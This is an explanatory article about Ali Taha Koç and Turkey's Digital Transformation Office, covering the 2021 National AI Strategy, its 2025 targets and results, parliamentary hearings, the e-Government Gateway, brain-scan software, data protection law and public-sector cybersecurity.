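# Ali Taha Koç and Turkey's national artificial intelligence strategy

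## Ali Taha Koç and the office he headed

Ali Taha Koç, born in Ankara in 1980, is a Turkish electrical engineer who became head of the Digital Transformation Office of the Turkish Presidency in September 2018. The office coordinated the state's online services, its use of big data and artificial intelligence (AI), and the cybersecurity of public bodies. In 2021 it published Turkey's first National AI Strategy with the Ministry of Industry and Technology. Koç explained this work to parliamentary committees in November 2021 and January 2023, and much of what follows is based on the verbatim minutes of those hearings. The office closed in 2025, and Koç now runs the telecoms company Turkcell.

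### From Intel to the Presidency

Koç took his first degree at Bilkent University in Ankara in 2001, then a master's and a doctorate at the University of Texas at Dallas, all in electrical engineering and all on full scholarships. He joined Intel in the United States in 2006. OECD's *Ali Taha Koç*, the official biography on a conference site, credits him with 61 patents and 23 scientific articles from his years there, and adds that Intel named him one of its ten most prolific inventors in 2013. His specialism was wireless communication. He drew on it at the 2023 hearing, when a member asked why village children had been unable to get online for lessons during the pandemic. Koç replied that, with Turkey's terrain, ground networks alone could hardly cover the whole country.

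He returned to Turkey in 2014 as a chief counsellor at the Prime Ministry. That year he also became head of information technology at the Presidency, where he managed the creation of a State Information Coordination Center. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appointed him to the Digital Transformation Office on 12 September 2018. He was an engineer with four years in the central administration, and he had no ministry of his own. While in the job, he also sat on the board of Türksat, the satellite and cable company that houses the infrastructure of the state's online portal, and taught graduate courses at Bilkent.

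Koç still headed the office at his second hearing, on 12 January 2023, where he said that it always recommended BiP, a messaging app made by Turkcell, as a domestic alternative to WhatsApp. He later became Turkcell's chief executive, and in July 2026 he was elected chair of the technology group of GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The group represents more than 1,000 operators and companies, according to *Turkcell Genel Müdürü Dr. Ali Taha Koç, GSMA Teknoloji Grubu Başkanı oldu* (Gün, 2026).

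### A small office with a direct line to the president

In July 2018 Turkey replaced its parliamentary system, in which a prime minister led the government, with a presidential one. The first decree of the new system, published on 10 July, set out how the Presidency was organised and created the Digital Transformation Office in Article 525. The best official description of the office is the state auditor's report on its last full year, Sayıştay (Court of Accounts, 2025), which covers its legal basis, duties, staff and finances.

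The office had its own legal personality and budget, and administrative and financial autonomy. It answered directly to the president and reported regularly to the Presidency. The president also set the maximum pay for its staff. The laws on public procurement, public financial management and control, and travel allowances did not apply to it. It could employ an internal auditor but did not have to, and at the time of the audit it was still working on hiring one. Sayıştay nonetheless found its 2024 accounts reliable in all important respects.

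Its list of duties was long. The office was to:

- lead the digital transformation of the public sector, following aims and strategies that the president set;
- act as intermediary for online public services and coordinate the institutions behind them;
- develop strategies for big data in government and lead AI applications in priority areas;
- develop projects to improve information security and cybersecurity;
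- give the Presidency's budget department its opinion on other bodies' digital investment proposals, and follow the resulting projects;
- propose policy, and carry out any other task the president gave it.

Most of these duties involved coordination, and none let the office take over a ministry's databases or run its services. Its strongest formal means of influence was probably its opinion on investment proposals, since a ministry that wanted money for a new system had a reason to care what the office thought. Otherwise, its influence depended on the president's backing and on meetings. Koç told parliament in 2021 that the vice president chaired a meeting of all the ministries every two months on cutting bureaucracy and on "Digital Turkey", the office's slogan.

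The office was also small. Sayıştay counted 121 employees, including 17 support staff. The office spent about 708 million lira in 2024, including some 512 million on goods and services and 164 million on salaries. Its ordinary allocation from the Presidency was only 293 million. It received another 200 million to keep the state's online portal running, and 180 million from the Treasury for e-government projects in Northern Cyprus.

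### The e-Government Gateway

That portal, the e-Government Gateway (e-Devlet Kapısı), is where most people in Turkey met the office's work. It is a single website through which they pay taxes and fines, register an address, check pension contributions or apply for a passport. It is older than the office: it opened in 2008 with 22 services. By November 2021, according to the minutes of Koç's first hearing, TBMM's *Dijital Mecralar Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2021), it offered 6,116 services from 836 institutions and had 57.1 million users. At the second hearing, in TBMM's *Sanayi, Ticaret, Enerji, Tabii Kaynaklar, Bilgi ve Teknoloji Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2023), Koç gave figures of more than 6,700 services, over 940 institutions and about 62 million users. (TBMM is the Turkish abbreviation for the parliament.)

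Koç put that last figure at 92 per cent of everyone entitled to a password. His own numbers give a slightly higher share, 94 or 95 per cent, because he subtracted 19 million children under 15 from a population of 84 million to get 65 or 66 million possible users. The number of accounts is only a loose measure of use. Tacettin Bayır, a member for İzmir, said that grandchildren log in on behalf of their parents and grandparents, and expected the percentages to become realistic only in fifteen or twenty years.

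The figures for older people support him a little. In 2021 Koç told members that 74 per cent of those over 65 used the Gateway, against 97 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. The office had begun sending staff to the homes of older people who asked for it, to give them a password and a short lesson, and had reached 42,000 of them. By January 2023 it had reached 80,000, but Koç still gave the share as 74 per cent. Either the visits were too few to raise the share or he was reusing an old figure.

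With thousands of services on one site, people could no longer find what they needed, so the office grouped services by subject. "My Vehicles", which opened in June 2020, put on one page the vehicle tax paid to the Treasury, the tolls paid to the Transport Ministry, the Interior Ministry's traffic fines and the Environment Ministry's emissions test. By January 2023 people had used it 380 million times.

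Each ministry kept its own system and records, and the Gateway gave the public a single point of access to them. The office had limited means to fix problems in the ministries' systems. Ayhan Altıntaş, a member for Ankara, complained in 2021 that a driver could pay a traffic fine and still see it on the screen, next to a notice that paid debts would continue to appear. Koç answered that the office used a monitoring system called Radar to track how quickly each service responded, and that it warned the institution running a service if it became too slow. He conceded that problems with little-used services sometimes went unnoticed.

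### How Koç explained artificial intelligence

Koç presented the Gateway, AI and cybersecurity as parts of one chain, in which services that move online produce data, AI turns the data into something of value, and cybersecurity protects the whole. In 2021 he told the committee that AI, by what he called a very simple definition, means machines or software systems that can decide like a human.

He added that such a system cannot learn by itself and that someone must first give it digital data. He compared it to a baby, which has to touch something hot before it understands heat. The examples engineers give a system are its training data. For instance, a program meant to recognise vehicles processes many pictures of them, and its internal settings change gradually until its answers are correct. The content of those pictures largely determines what it can recognise afterwards.

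Koç also told the committee that an AI system locks up when it meets something it has not learned, like a computer showing a blue error screen. This second conclusion holds up less well, and a video he showed members in 2023 is evidence against it. The video showed a Tesla behind a horse-drawn cart. Koç explained that nobody had taught the car's software about horse carts, so the display identified the cart first as a lorry and then, because it moved slowly, as a person. The software did not stop but gave a wrong answer from the categories it had. This is more troublesome than freezing, which at least makes it obvious that something is wrong.

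### Two questions from members of parliament

Members of both committees were warm towards Koç, and several called the office one of the best things to come out of the presidential system. But two of them asked about the office's position in the state, and neither got a full answer at the hearing.

Ravza Kavakcı Kan, an Istanbul MP from the president's AK Party, raised the matter in 2021. She listed other bodies working in the same field, including the ministries of industry and transport and the telecommunications regulator, and the committee's chair added the Interior Ministry. She said that the office, judging by its guides and strategy, set strategy and principles, yet "at the same time you are in the field", and she asked how that worked.

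The office's duties included both proposing policy and leading AI applications, and it did both. While it was writing the National AI Strategy, it was also building software with Gazi University in Ankara to flag urgent brain scans for doctors. A body in that position helps set priorities, runs projects under them, and advises on everyone else's proposals. One argument for this arrangement is that an office that has built something knows what ministries will struggle with, and Koç did describe the brain-scan software as a way to show public bodies what they could do with their data. The objection is that nobody independent of the work judges whether it went well.

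Koç replied that the office cooperated with others, through meetings under Vice President Fuat Oktay for e-government and through commissions in all the ministries for AI, as the strategy provided. He argued that digital transformation affected everyone and that there was much the office could not do alone. His reply explains how the office avoided conflicting with the ministries' work, but not whether one body should hold both roles.

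In 2023, Altıntaş asked whether the office, which took its instructions from the president, also served the political party the president led, and if so, whether it would do the same for other parties. As an example, he asked whether the office could measure how far a party leader's speech had spread among Twitter users, whether it did such work, and whether it would share the results. Altıntaş knew Koç well. He had taught him at Bilkent, and in 2021 he mentioned that the two still taught together there. He also credited the office with changing attitudes in Turkish institutions, which had never shared data willingly. Years earlier, he recalled, the military mapping command had at first refused to give his team a digital map for a project on broadcasting frequencies, on the grounds that maps were secret.

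Koç said only "all right" at that point, and the chair moved on to other members. In his closing remarks he discussed the hacking of user accounts, incentives for data centres, rural internet coverage, machine consciousness and foreign social media platforms, but he did not return to the subject of the party. He acknowledged that he had left some of Altıntaş's questions unanswered, because Altıntaş had asked the most, and promised written replies. The chair had given him about ten minutes, so the omission is no evidence that the answer was yes. However, the TBMM minutes do not contain a plain no, which would have taken a few seconds to say.

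### Closure and the transfer of its duties

Yusuf Tancan succeeded Koç. Sayıştay's staff list for 2024 shows an acting head. Presidential Decree No. 183 closed the office soon afterward.

Sayıştay gives the date of that decree's publication as 28 March 2024, which must be a misprint for 2025. A Constitutional Court ruling dates the preceding decree, No. 182, to 26 March 2025 (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2025). The issue numbers of the Official Gazette, where Turkish laws and decrees appear, also point to 2025. Issue 32846 came out on 19 March 2025 (Kaya, *The Turkish Cyber Security Law*), and the closing decree appeared nine issues later, in issue 32855.

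By that time the president had already created the Cybersecurity Presidency, the body that would take over, through Decree No. 177 of 7 January 2025. The Anayasa Mahkemesi (2025) addressed this decree in another ruling. A Cybersecurity Law followed in March. *A New Era for Cybersecurity in Türkiye* (Ceyhan, 2025) describes the appointment of the body's first head, Ümit Önal, which did not come until 24 October 2025.

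Two months later, on 24 December 2025, the president signed Decree No. 192, which added public-sector AI and digital government to the Cybersecurity Presidency's tasks and set up a General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence inside it. The decree took effect the next day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Decree No. 192 amending the Presidential Decree*, the new tasks include legislative work on AI applications in the public sector. More than 130 members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decree's list of posts (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2026). A similar group had earlier contested parts of the founding decree.

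The directorate still existed on 1 October 2026, when the Official Gazette published a round of appointments. The academic Osman Gazi Güçlütürk became its head, the news site Haberler reported in *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan Siber Güvenlik Başkanlığı'na atamalar* (2026). Yusuf Tancan became one of the two new deputy heads of the Cybersecurity Presidency, according to Habertürk's *Siber Güvenlik Başkanlığı'na üst düzey atamalar* (2026).

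## How the national AI strategy was built and what became of its targets

The National AI Strategy began as Measure 473.1 of the Presidential Annual Program for 2021, which made the Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Industry and Technology jointly responsible for writing it. They finished by the summer. A presidential circular of 20 August 2021 put the strategy into effect, and the launch followed on 24 August. Koç presented it to parliament less than three months later.

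### Drafting

According to the English edition of the Turkish government's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), the drafters interviewed 7 bodies of the Presidency, 16 ministries, 13 bodies attached to ministries, 38 private companies, 26 universities and 3 non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The document also lists 103 experts from different disciplines. The other six figures add up to 103, so these are probably the same interviews counted by person.

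The office and the ministry also ran two workshops on the country's strengths and weaknesses in AI, with 40 participants from public institutions, 38 from companies, 26 from academia and 4 from NGOs. They surveyed companies in technology parks and research centres, and consulted experts from four countries that already had a strategy.

Koç told parliament in 2021 that the two bodies had prepared the strategy with "all our stakeholders", which overstates how broad the consultation was. Government, business and universities were well represented, but civil society had only 3 of the 103 interviews and 4 of the 108 workshop places. The breakdown has no separate entry for trade unions, although the drafters expected AI to automate routine jobs and wrote about the social tensions that could follow.

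The drafters compared the recommendations of the OECD and the World Economic Forum with other countries' strategies, found that most used similar headings, and adopted similar ones for Turkey's strategy. They called it "exploratory" because it was the country's first and the technology was moving quickly, and they expected to revise it along the way.

### Priorities, measures and committees

The strategy has six priorities, each with between three and five objectives:

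- training AI experts and increasing employment in the field (four objectives);
- supporting research, entrepreneurship and innovation (four);
- easier access to good data and technical infrastructure, which includes the National Data Dictionary (four);
- regulation to speed up social and economic adaptation (four);
- international cooperation (three);
- structural and labour transformation, meaning the use of AI in public bodies and companies and the retraining of their staff (five).

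The strategy sets out 119 measures under these 24 objectives, which particular institutions had to turn into detailed actions. The English edition gives the number of measures but does not list them or name the institution responsible for each. Koç told members in November 2021 that the responsible institutions had received their measures and started work.

The governance chapter described two layers. The upper layer consisted of a steering committee, an advisory group from business, universities and NGOs, and coordination groups for the ministries that had to prepare action plans. The lower layer handled technical and administrative work, which the office coordinated with a department of the industry ministry and the AI institute of TÜBİTAK, the state research council. Working groups on infrastructure, data, human resources, trustworthy AI, and law and ethics were to support them.

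On 4 February 2025, Yusuf Tancan, then acting head of the office, told a parliamentary inquiry into AI how this had worked. According to the minutes in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the vice president, deputy ministers and heads of institutions sat on the steering committee, which had met four times, or about once every ten months since the launch. The vice president's "Digital Turkey" meetings took place every two months in Koç's time. The governance chapter does not require any of these bodies to publish a yearly value for each target, which mattered more than the number of committees.

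The Public AI Ecosystem is an example of a commitment passed down through this structure. It belongs to the sixth priority, whose first objective is for the Digital Transformation Office to set up a shared environment for AI projects in public institutions. The office's Department of Big Data and AI Applications was responsible for coordinating it. The target was at least 40 projects by 2025.

The office needed a partner with a research budget, so it opened a call for projects with TÜBİTAK in 2023. Public bodies could propose AI systems for their own needs, in fields from finance to farming, with a budget of 10 million lira per project. Of 26 applications, 5 had become working projects by February 2025. A second call, in 2024, raised the budget to 15 million lira and drew applications from 16 institutions, which were still preparing their technical requirements. The process did turn the strategy's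 priorities into projects at public institutions, but it started two years late and produced an eighth of the projects planned.

### The 2025 targets and Koç's version of them

The strategy has seven headline targets for 2025, and Koç usually quoted four of them. The table compares the Turkish government's wording with what he told the two committees, as TBMM recorded it in 2021 and 2023.

| Wording in the strategy | Koç in November 2021 | Koç in January 2023 |
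|---|---|---|
| "The contribution of AI to GDP will be raised to 5%" | AI on its own will account for 5 per cent of GDP | AI's contribution, on its own, will rise to 5 per cent |
| "Employment in the field of AI will be increased to 50,000 people" | Jobs for 50,000 people; "we will train 50,000 AI experts" | 50,000 jobs, including data analysts, algorithm specialists and programmers |
| The number of "graduate-level diploma holders in the field of AI" is to reach 10,000 | 10,000 postgraduate graduates | The same |
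| "Turkey ranks among the top 20 countries in international AI indices" | A place in the top 20 | The same |

The three targets he left out were 1,000 AI staff in central and local government, priority for locally developed AI in public procurement, and an active part in international standards. The six priorities include another 34 targets, a few of which repeat the headline ones.

Koç's account is mostly accurate, but in 2021 he referred to 50,000 trained experts instead of 50,000 jobs. A government can train people itself, but it also needs employers willing to hire them to meet a jobs target. In 2023 he called the jobs target the most important one and listed a range of occupations broader than experts. The English edition does not define who counts as employed in AI, so the number could vary considerably depending on who counted.

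Ali Taha Koç also unintentionally undermined the index target, which does not name an index. At the 2021 hearing, Abdullah Koç, a member for Ağrı, asked which countries ranked highest in AI. Ali Taha Koç declined to give a single answer because, he said, any country he named would do worse in another index, and everyone had begun making their own. This is a fair point about AI rankings and a good reason for a target to name its index.

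### What 5 per cent of GDP would mean

The GDP target sounds like the most concrete of the four. It is actually the hardest to interpret, and some arithmetic helps.

Turkey's GDP was about $1.32 trillion in 2024, according to the Turkish Statistical Institute, and 5 per cent of that is $66 billion, or about $1.3 million a year for each of 50,000 AI workers. The average across the economy's nearly 33 million workers was around $40,000. GDP was nearer $800 billion when the strategy was launched, which gives $40 billion, or $800,000 per AI worker, still implausibly high. If each of the 50,000 produced $100,000 a year, which would be a good result, together they would add $5 billion, or 0.4 per cent of GDP.

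"Contribution" must therefore include the extra output of everyone who uses AI, such as a bank that catches more fraud or a factory that repairs a machine before it breaks, and not just the output of people employed in AI. This broader reading is sensible and fits a strategy that aims to spread AI through every sector, but it is not what most listeners would take from Koç's statement that AI on its own would account for 5 per cent of GDP.

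It also makes the target very hard to check. National accounts record what banks and factories produce, but not how much less they would have produced without AI. Somebody would have to estimate that with surveys or an economic model, and would need a starting value to know whether the share had been "raised". The English edition gives neither a method nor a starting value.

Koç's use of a well-known forecast has the same ambiguity. In 2021 he told members that AI was expected to add $15 trillion to the global economy by 2030. In 2023 he described the $15 trillion as the economic size of AI itself, and a few sentences later as "this market". He said Turkey could have a very large share of it if it reached 50,000 AI jobs.

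The first version is a forecast for the whole economy, and it gives the 5 per cent target some support. World output is around $110 trillion, so $15 trillion would be about 14 per cent of it, and 5 per cent by 2025 would be a plausible interim level for a country that adopted AI quickly. The second version is a mistake. In 2025 Tancan returned to the additional-growth version and separately estimated the AI market at $277 billion in 2024, rising to $2.3 trillion in 2031. Even the 2031 estimate is less than a sixth of Koç's figure for the market. If the GDP target had referred to sales of AI, Turkey would have needed sales equal to almost a quarter of the 2024 world market.

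### Jobs, fibre and emigration

Members of both committees raised objections, mostly about people. In 2021 Abdullah Koç said many feared "a large army of unemployed" once AI became widespread, and asked what the state was doing about employment. Ali Taha Koç answered his questions on country rankings and law faculties but not this one, though he promised written replies to every question.

Zeynep Yıldız, a member for Ankara, thought the target of 50,000 jobs was realistic and asked Koç about planning for young people. Koç said most of the jobs would probably go to the young, but the office also wanted to retrain programmers with fifteen or twenty years of experience. He argued that it was easier to make an AI engineer by teaching a programmer some data science and AI than by starting from nothing.

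This is a convincing way to fill AI posts quickly, but it does little to answer fears of mass unemployment, since experienced programmers are among the people best able to look after themselves. The scale is also too small, as 50,000 jobs would be about 0.15 per cent of Turkish employment. The strategy goes further than Koç did at the hearing. Its objectives include training and certifying the existing workforce, and it sets a target of reaching at least 350,000 people through applied training and awareness work in innovation centres.

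Koç suggested that people without technical training could label training data, for instance by marking the cars in pictures, which he described as very simple work. The office was planning a project on it with the state's defence industry agency. He joked that coffeehouse regulars who play okey, a game with tiles, should stop throwing tiles and throw labels instead, and the chair advised him not to offend them. Labelling does create paid work, but Koç gave no figures for pay or jobs, and it is not clear whether a labeller would have counted towards the 50,000.

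The question came up again in January 2023, when Müzeyyen Şevkin, a member for Adana, said that one young person in four was out of work and asked whether AI could replace people. Koç replied that it "definitely" could not, because people would be the ones producing it, but that the way work is done would change. He said the word "miner" now made him think of a data miner rather than a coal miner. His argument that AI cannot replace people because people produce it is weak, since people also build excavators, and an excavator still replaces many workers with shovels. His point that work would change is more reasonable, but it leaves out how a coal miner would become a data miner, which was more or less what Şevkin wanted to know.

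Altıntaş, Koç's former teacher, had a different complaint. He said in 2021 that the state should first put its resources into the many people of "real intelligence" who were unemployed. In 2023 he added that Turkey was losing its "organic intelligence" abroad. He had heard that even competition winners at Teknofest, the national technology festival, wanted to leave, and he warned against trying to make up for lost people with AI.

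Koç did not respond to the point about emigration at the hearing. He could have cited the strategy's target of a yearly study of the AI brain drain and of people returning. Such a study could have shown whether Altıntaş was right or was generalising from a few prize-winners. Emigration was also a problem for the jobs target, since experts who train at home and then move abroad add nothing to employment in Turkey.

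The two men were closer on infrastructure. Altıntaş thought Turkey's fibre-optic network was weak, especially compared with South Korea's, and recalled hearing the president admit that the country had fallen "a little behind". He also doubted that data centres could cover their costs at Turkish electricity prices. Koç had agreed in 2021 that fast connections were essential, and said the office was working with the Transport Ministry on fibre and 5G. In 2023 he described incentives for data centres: free land, seven years of social security contributions paid by the state, and, later, cheaper electricity.

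That was his most specific answer to any of these objections, although the electricity discount was still a promise. The strategy has no target for fibre. Its infrastructure targets cover shared computing power, cloud platforms and open data, and another ministry was responsible for the network that all three depend on.

### What happened to the targets

Koç had left before the results came in. Tancan told the 2025 inquiry that institutions had completed 60 per cent of a first set of actions, for 2021–2024. He mentioned new degree programmes, scholarships and more powerful shared computers. The completion rate should be read cautiously, because an institution can complete an action by opening a programme, even if nobody graduates from it.

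The action plan for 2024–2025 added 71 actions and put more emphasis on training people, on AI in companies, and on generative AI, which produces text or images. The added emphasis on generative AI was overdue, since ChatGPT appeared fifteen months after the strategy and the 2021 targets had little to do with systems like it.

Tancan then went through a list of figures for AI in Turkey. The table compares the figures in TBMM with the 2025 targets.

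| Target for 2025 | Position in February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI start-ups | 1,004 | Met |
| At least 1,000 postgraduate theses on AI | 3,301 | Met |
| Top 20 in international AI indices | 53rd of 188 (Oxford); 34th of 83 (Tortoise Media) | Well short |
| 5,000 academics working on AI | 1,326 | Well short |
| At least 40 projects in the Public AI Ecosystem | 5 under way | Well short |
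| 10,000 postgraduate diploma holders | 357 programmes, but no count of graduates | No figure |
| 50,000 people employed in AI | – | No figure |
| 1,000 AI staff in public institutions | – | No figure |
| AI's contribution to GDP at 5 per cent | – | No figure |

The two successes are real, but the figures behind them are uncertain. Tancan gave no starting year for the theses, so some of the 3,301 may be older than the strategy, and the start-up count depends on what counts as an AI company. The figures also date from eleven months before the deadline, so some of the gaps on the unmet targets may have narrowed, but they were large. The number of academics would have had to almost quadruple in less than a year.

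Counting each thesis as one degree gives a rough estimate that Turkey had produced about a third of the 10,000 postgraduates. The estimate excludes an unknown number of people with master's degrees that require no thesis.

The same cannot be done for jobs. Tancan said that more than 60,000 students belonged to the university AI clubs in a network the office had started in January 2024, and that 2,987 students had received training through it. These figures are signs of interest, and perhaps of a future supply of workers, but they do not measure employment. The strategy also aimed to give awareness training to at least 50,000 public employees, but the office had begun piloting its own programme, at the Defence Ministry, only in December 2024.

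So the government could report on what was easy to count, such as companies, theses and programmes. The two targets that Koç put first in parliament, GDP and jobs, appear never to have been measured. The way the drafters had framed the GDP target made this almost inevitable. Jobs could have been measured with a definition and a yearly survey of employers, and the strategy's targets already included yearly surveys of the AI workforce.

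The office closed in March 2025, seven weeks after Tancan's appearance and nine months before the targets fell due. The government did not announce the next plan, which covers 2026–2030, until June 2026.

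## Public data, privacy and cybersecurity

Koç's most frequent motto was that data, even if they are coal, can become diamond once someone sorts and processes them correctly. He explained it most fully in *Veriniz Kömür Olsa Bile İşlendiğinde Elmasa Dönüşebilir* (2021), an interview with the state broadcaster's journal, TRT Akademi. One person's purchases at the corner shop are of little interest to anyone else, but the purchases of everyone in the street can show whether a new supermarket would be profitable there. He thought the office's most important duty was to do the same with the data of public bodies.

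### Sorting the coal

Public bodies often use the same word for different things. "Address" can mean where a person is registered, where they live or where they receive post, and a program that joins two such databases will mix them up. The office's National Data Dictionary was meant to prevent this. Koç told the 2021 committee that the project had started and would give public bodies a common language, list their data in one inventory and give each item a single standard form. Fourteen months later, according to the TBMM minutes, he described the same aims, still in the future tense. He did not tell either committee how many institutions had supplied definitions.

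Turkey has already standardised how it identifies public bodies, which is much easier than agreeing on the meaning of everything in their databases. Each body has a number in a register called DETSİS, much as each citizen has an identity number, and institutions use these numbers to send one another electronic letters. Koç said in 2023 that all of them could do this.

A dictionary also doesn't establish who is responsible for the data. In *Kamunun Dijitalleşmesinde Millî Teknoloji Hamlesi*, a chapter for the Turkish Academy of Sciences, Koç argued that if institutions had firm control of their own data, it would be easier to establish which data belonged to others. The state could then name someone responsible for any new data derived from existing data as soon as they were created. If the tax authority combined its vehicle records with the Interior Ministry's addresses, for example, someone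 would have to correct mistakes in the result, decide who could see it and answer for any leak.

Koç proposed no rule for choosing between the two institutions. He left the details to a planned Public Data Space, where institutions would share data under defined roles, and to a national data strategy that the office had not yet published.

Koç also promised a national open data portal that would exclude personal data, state secrets and trade secrets. Two members gave good reasons for one in 2023. Altıntaş said he could not find out how many people had become Turkish citizens. Şevkin had visited Germany with a parliamentary committee and could not get a clear figure from Turkish diplomats for how many citizens lived there. Koç answered neither point at the hearing. Şevkin's figure may be hard to produce, since people move without telling a consulate. But the state must know whom it has naturalised,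 so a lack of standards probably did not keep Altıntaş from getting his figure.

The public cloud plan was at an equally early stage. Under it, public bodies would rent computing power from commercial providers and stop building their own data centres. Koç told the 2023 committee that work on the cloud strategy had begun and that it would cut spending on computing infrastructure by up to 50 per cent, but he did not explain the estimate. He also hoped it would help bring Amazon, Google and Microsoft to Turkey.

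This fit awkwardly with a 2019 presidential circular that his own office was responsible for implementing. The circular bars public bodies from storing their data in the cloud, except on their own systems or with domestic providers under their control. Foreign companies could have sold cloud services to Turkish firms, but to host public data they would have needed a change in the rule or a Turkish partner.

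When Koç last reported to parliament, the dictionary and the cloud plan had been promised but not delivered. In his chapter, he had given 2023 as the publication date for a related Digital State Strategy, but no date for the data strategy.

### Why a country might want its own data

Koç showed both committees videos of driverless cars crashing, and in 2023 he concluded from them that every country should build its own database. The videos support only part of this conclusion. Koç said the cars failed because their training data lacked unusual situations, but a country that collects data alone will record fewer such situations than several countries that pool their data.

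Koç gave a better example in the same presentation. The office had used deepfake technology, which produces realistic but false video, to animate the portrait of the mathematician Cahit Arf on the ten-lira note. Arf appeared to give one of his own speeches, but in Koç's voice, because the office had no digital recording of Arf's. A foreign database was unlikely to have one. Foreign databases are also unlikely to cover Turkish dialects or the yields of particular fields, because that information is local.

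In the TRT Akademi interview, Koç also made an economic argument that does not depend on the cars. He said that the big platforms offer a free service, collect users' data, make something valuable from it and sell it back to the same people. He thought the only way to end this cycle was to keep Turkey's data in Turkey. That would at least give Turkish companies a chance to use the data first, but it would not create companies able to use it.

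### The Turkish Brain Project

Koç's main example of the whole chain at work was the Turkish Brain Project, the brain-scan software that the office developed with Gazi University. He said the office had chosen health data because Turkey produces so many magnetic resonance (MR) scans, which show soft tissue such as the brain. His figures varied:

| Koç's account | Turkey | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
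| Hearing of November 2021 | 119 scans per 1,000 people | 52 |
| Academy of Sciences chapter | 195 scans per 1,000 people | – |
| Hearing of January 2023 | 12,462 scans per machine | 5,191 |

The chapter's figure comes from the Health Ministry's yearbook for 2019, and the total it gives is more than 15 million scans. In a population of 83 million, the rate of 119 per 1,000 people that Koç used in 2021 would give only about 10 million, so his number was probably out of date.

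The 2023 figure equals 34 scans per machine every day of the year. Koç joked that Turks love having MR scans, but a high number per machine can also mean that a country has too few machines. Either way, radiologists can read a limited number of scans a day, and an urgent case may wait behind dozens of ordinary ones.

The software changes the order of that queue. The team trained it on existing brain scans. When a new scan arrives, the software checks it for abnormalities within five to ten seconds. If it finds one, it sends the doctor a message that the patient is urgent. The developers also wanted to connect it to hospitals' system for storing and viewing images, so that it could rank the scans there by priority. The doctor still reads the scan and decides what to do, so the software is a decision support system, a point Koç insisted on in both hearings. He said that if the software detected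 a tumour and the doctor did not, people would sooner believe the doctor, though he expected later systems to decide better.

The software was running at Gazi University's hospital in 2021. By January 2023 the office was also using it at Ankara University and in Bursa and Erzincan.

Koç illustrated its value with two stories. In 2021 he told members about a patient who had a brain scan at two in the morning and was getting into a taxi when the doctor, alerted by the software, called them back to the emergency department. In 2023 he described a woman whose doctor realised, while she was still in the scanner, that she needed a biopsy. Without the software, he said, she would have waited at least a week or two for the radiologist's report.

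Both stories are plausible and show what the system is for, but they are not evidence of how well it works, because Koç chose them and gave no numbers for missed patients or false alarms. Missed patients matter especially because the system reorders a queue, so a patient whose urgent scan it overlooks may wait longer than before as others move ahead.

Koç gave no accuracy figure for the Turkish Brain Project to either committee or in his chapter. The chapter reports a success rate of over 90 per cent for another of the office's systems, the Digital Eye Project, which screens mammograms for breast cancer. Doctors and academics confirmed that result in tests at university hospitals, including those of Başkent and Ankara universities. The figure should not be applied to brain scans, which are different images showing different diseases.

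Even for mammograms, "over 90 per cent" could mean several things. It might mean that the software finds 90 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. In a routine screening of 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, such software would find four or five of the cancers and wrongly flag about 100 healthy women. That could still be useful to a busy radiologist, but most people would take "90 per cent" to mean something very different.

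A third project, on liver transplants, may be easier to judge. A living donor has to keep at least 30 per cent of their liver, and the office wanted software to calculate the volumes from CT scans before the operation. Radiologists already make these measurements, so they can compare the software's results with their own.

### Consent and its exceptions

All these projects needed patients' data. Koç said in 2023 that doctors gave the data to the office, but he did not say whether the patients had consented or whether the hospitals had anonymized the data first.

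The personal data protection law, which came into force in April 2016, treats health data as especially sensitive. When the office was building its software, the law allowed authorised institutions and people bound by confidentiality to process such data without consent for diagnosis, treatment and the planning of health services. It also exempts research with anonymised data. The project could have relied on either provision, but deleting the name from a head scan is not enough to anonymise it, because the scan also records the shape of the face.

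In 2021 a member of parliament asked Koç which countries led in AI. According to the TBMM minutes, he said that China was far ahead because it was "very relaxed" about data protection. He said a Chinese company had made the world's best face recognition algorithm because it could collect all the data it wanted, whereas a developer in Turkey had to get each person's consent, which took time and left the developer with less data.

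He was right that consent rules slow the collection of facial images, and he deserves some credit for accepting those rules rather than calling for their abolition. But the contrast with China was too simple on both sides. China's personal data law, which requires separate consent for sensitive data such as biometrics, had come into force seventeen days before he spoke. The law came too late to affect the algorithms he had in mind and leaves the Chinese state wide powers, but China's rules were no longer as relaxed as he said.

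The Turkish law also has large exceptions. In 2021 it already allowed biometric data to be processed without consent where another law provided for it, and a 2024 amendment added further grounds. More importantly, Article 28 exempts some state work entirely. The exemption covers preventive, protective and intelligence activities by authorised public bodies for national defence, national security, public order and similar purposes, as well as data processing by judicial authorities for investigations and trials.

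A Turkish start-up that wants to train a face recognition system therefore has to ask people first, while an intelligence service with the necessary legal powers does not. Koç's statement was broadly true of the companies and universities that might build such a system, but not of the public bodies most likely to use it on a crowd.

### From a circular to auditors

The state's main effort to protect its own data began with that 2019 circular, which President Erdoğan signed. It contains 21 security measures for public bodies. These bodies must store critical data, such as population, health and biometric records, securely in Turkey, and keep confidential information off social media and messaging apps. The circular also encourages them to use domestic products.

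The circular's twenty-one measures were too brief to show system administrators how to carry them out, so it gave the office the job of explaining them. The office published the Information and Communication Security Guide on 27 July 2020. The guide is about 240 pages long and applies to public institutions and to businesses that provide critical infrastructure. Anyone can download it, and Koç invited the public to comment on it.

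Koç told the 2023 committee that the institutions then wanted to know how to check that they were following it, so the office wrote an audit guide. Next they asked who would do the checking. The office prepared training with the Turkish Standards Institution, and by January 2023 there were 14 certified companies and institutions. Koç compared this to producing a medicine and then training doctors to administer it.

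The sequence is sensible, and he was right to say in 2021 that checking what people have done matters more than telling them what to do. But it had taken three and a half years to reach 14 auditors, and he did not say how many institutions they had audited or how many had passed.

### Hacked users and hacked systems

Koç called people the weakest link in cybersecurity and supported this with a figure of 85 per cent, which he described in three different ways. In 2021 he said that 85 per cent of attacks arise from human weaknesses. At a hearing in 2023 he said that 85 per cent begin with tricking someone into giving away information, and by the end of the hearing he was using the figure for attacks in which someone obtains a username and password. He gave no source. The American telecoms company Verizon reported in 2021 that 85 per cent of breaches involved people in some way, including through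 simple mistakes, which fits his 2021 claim but not the narrower ones from 2023.

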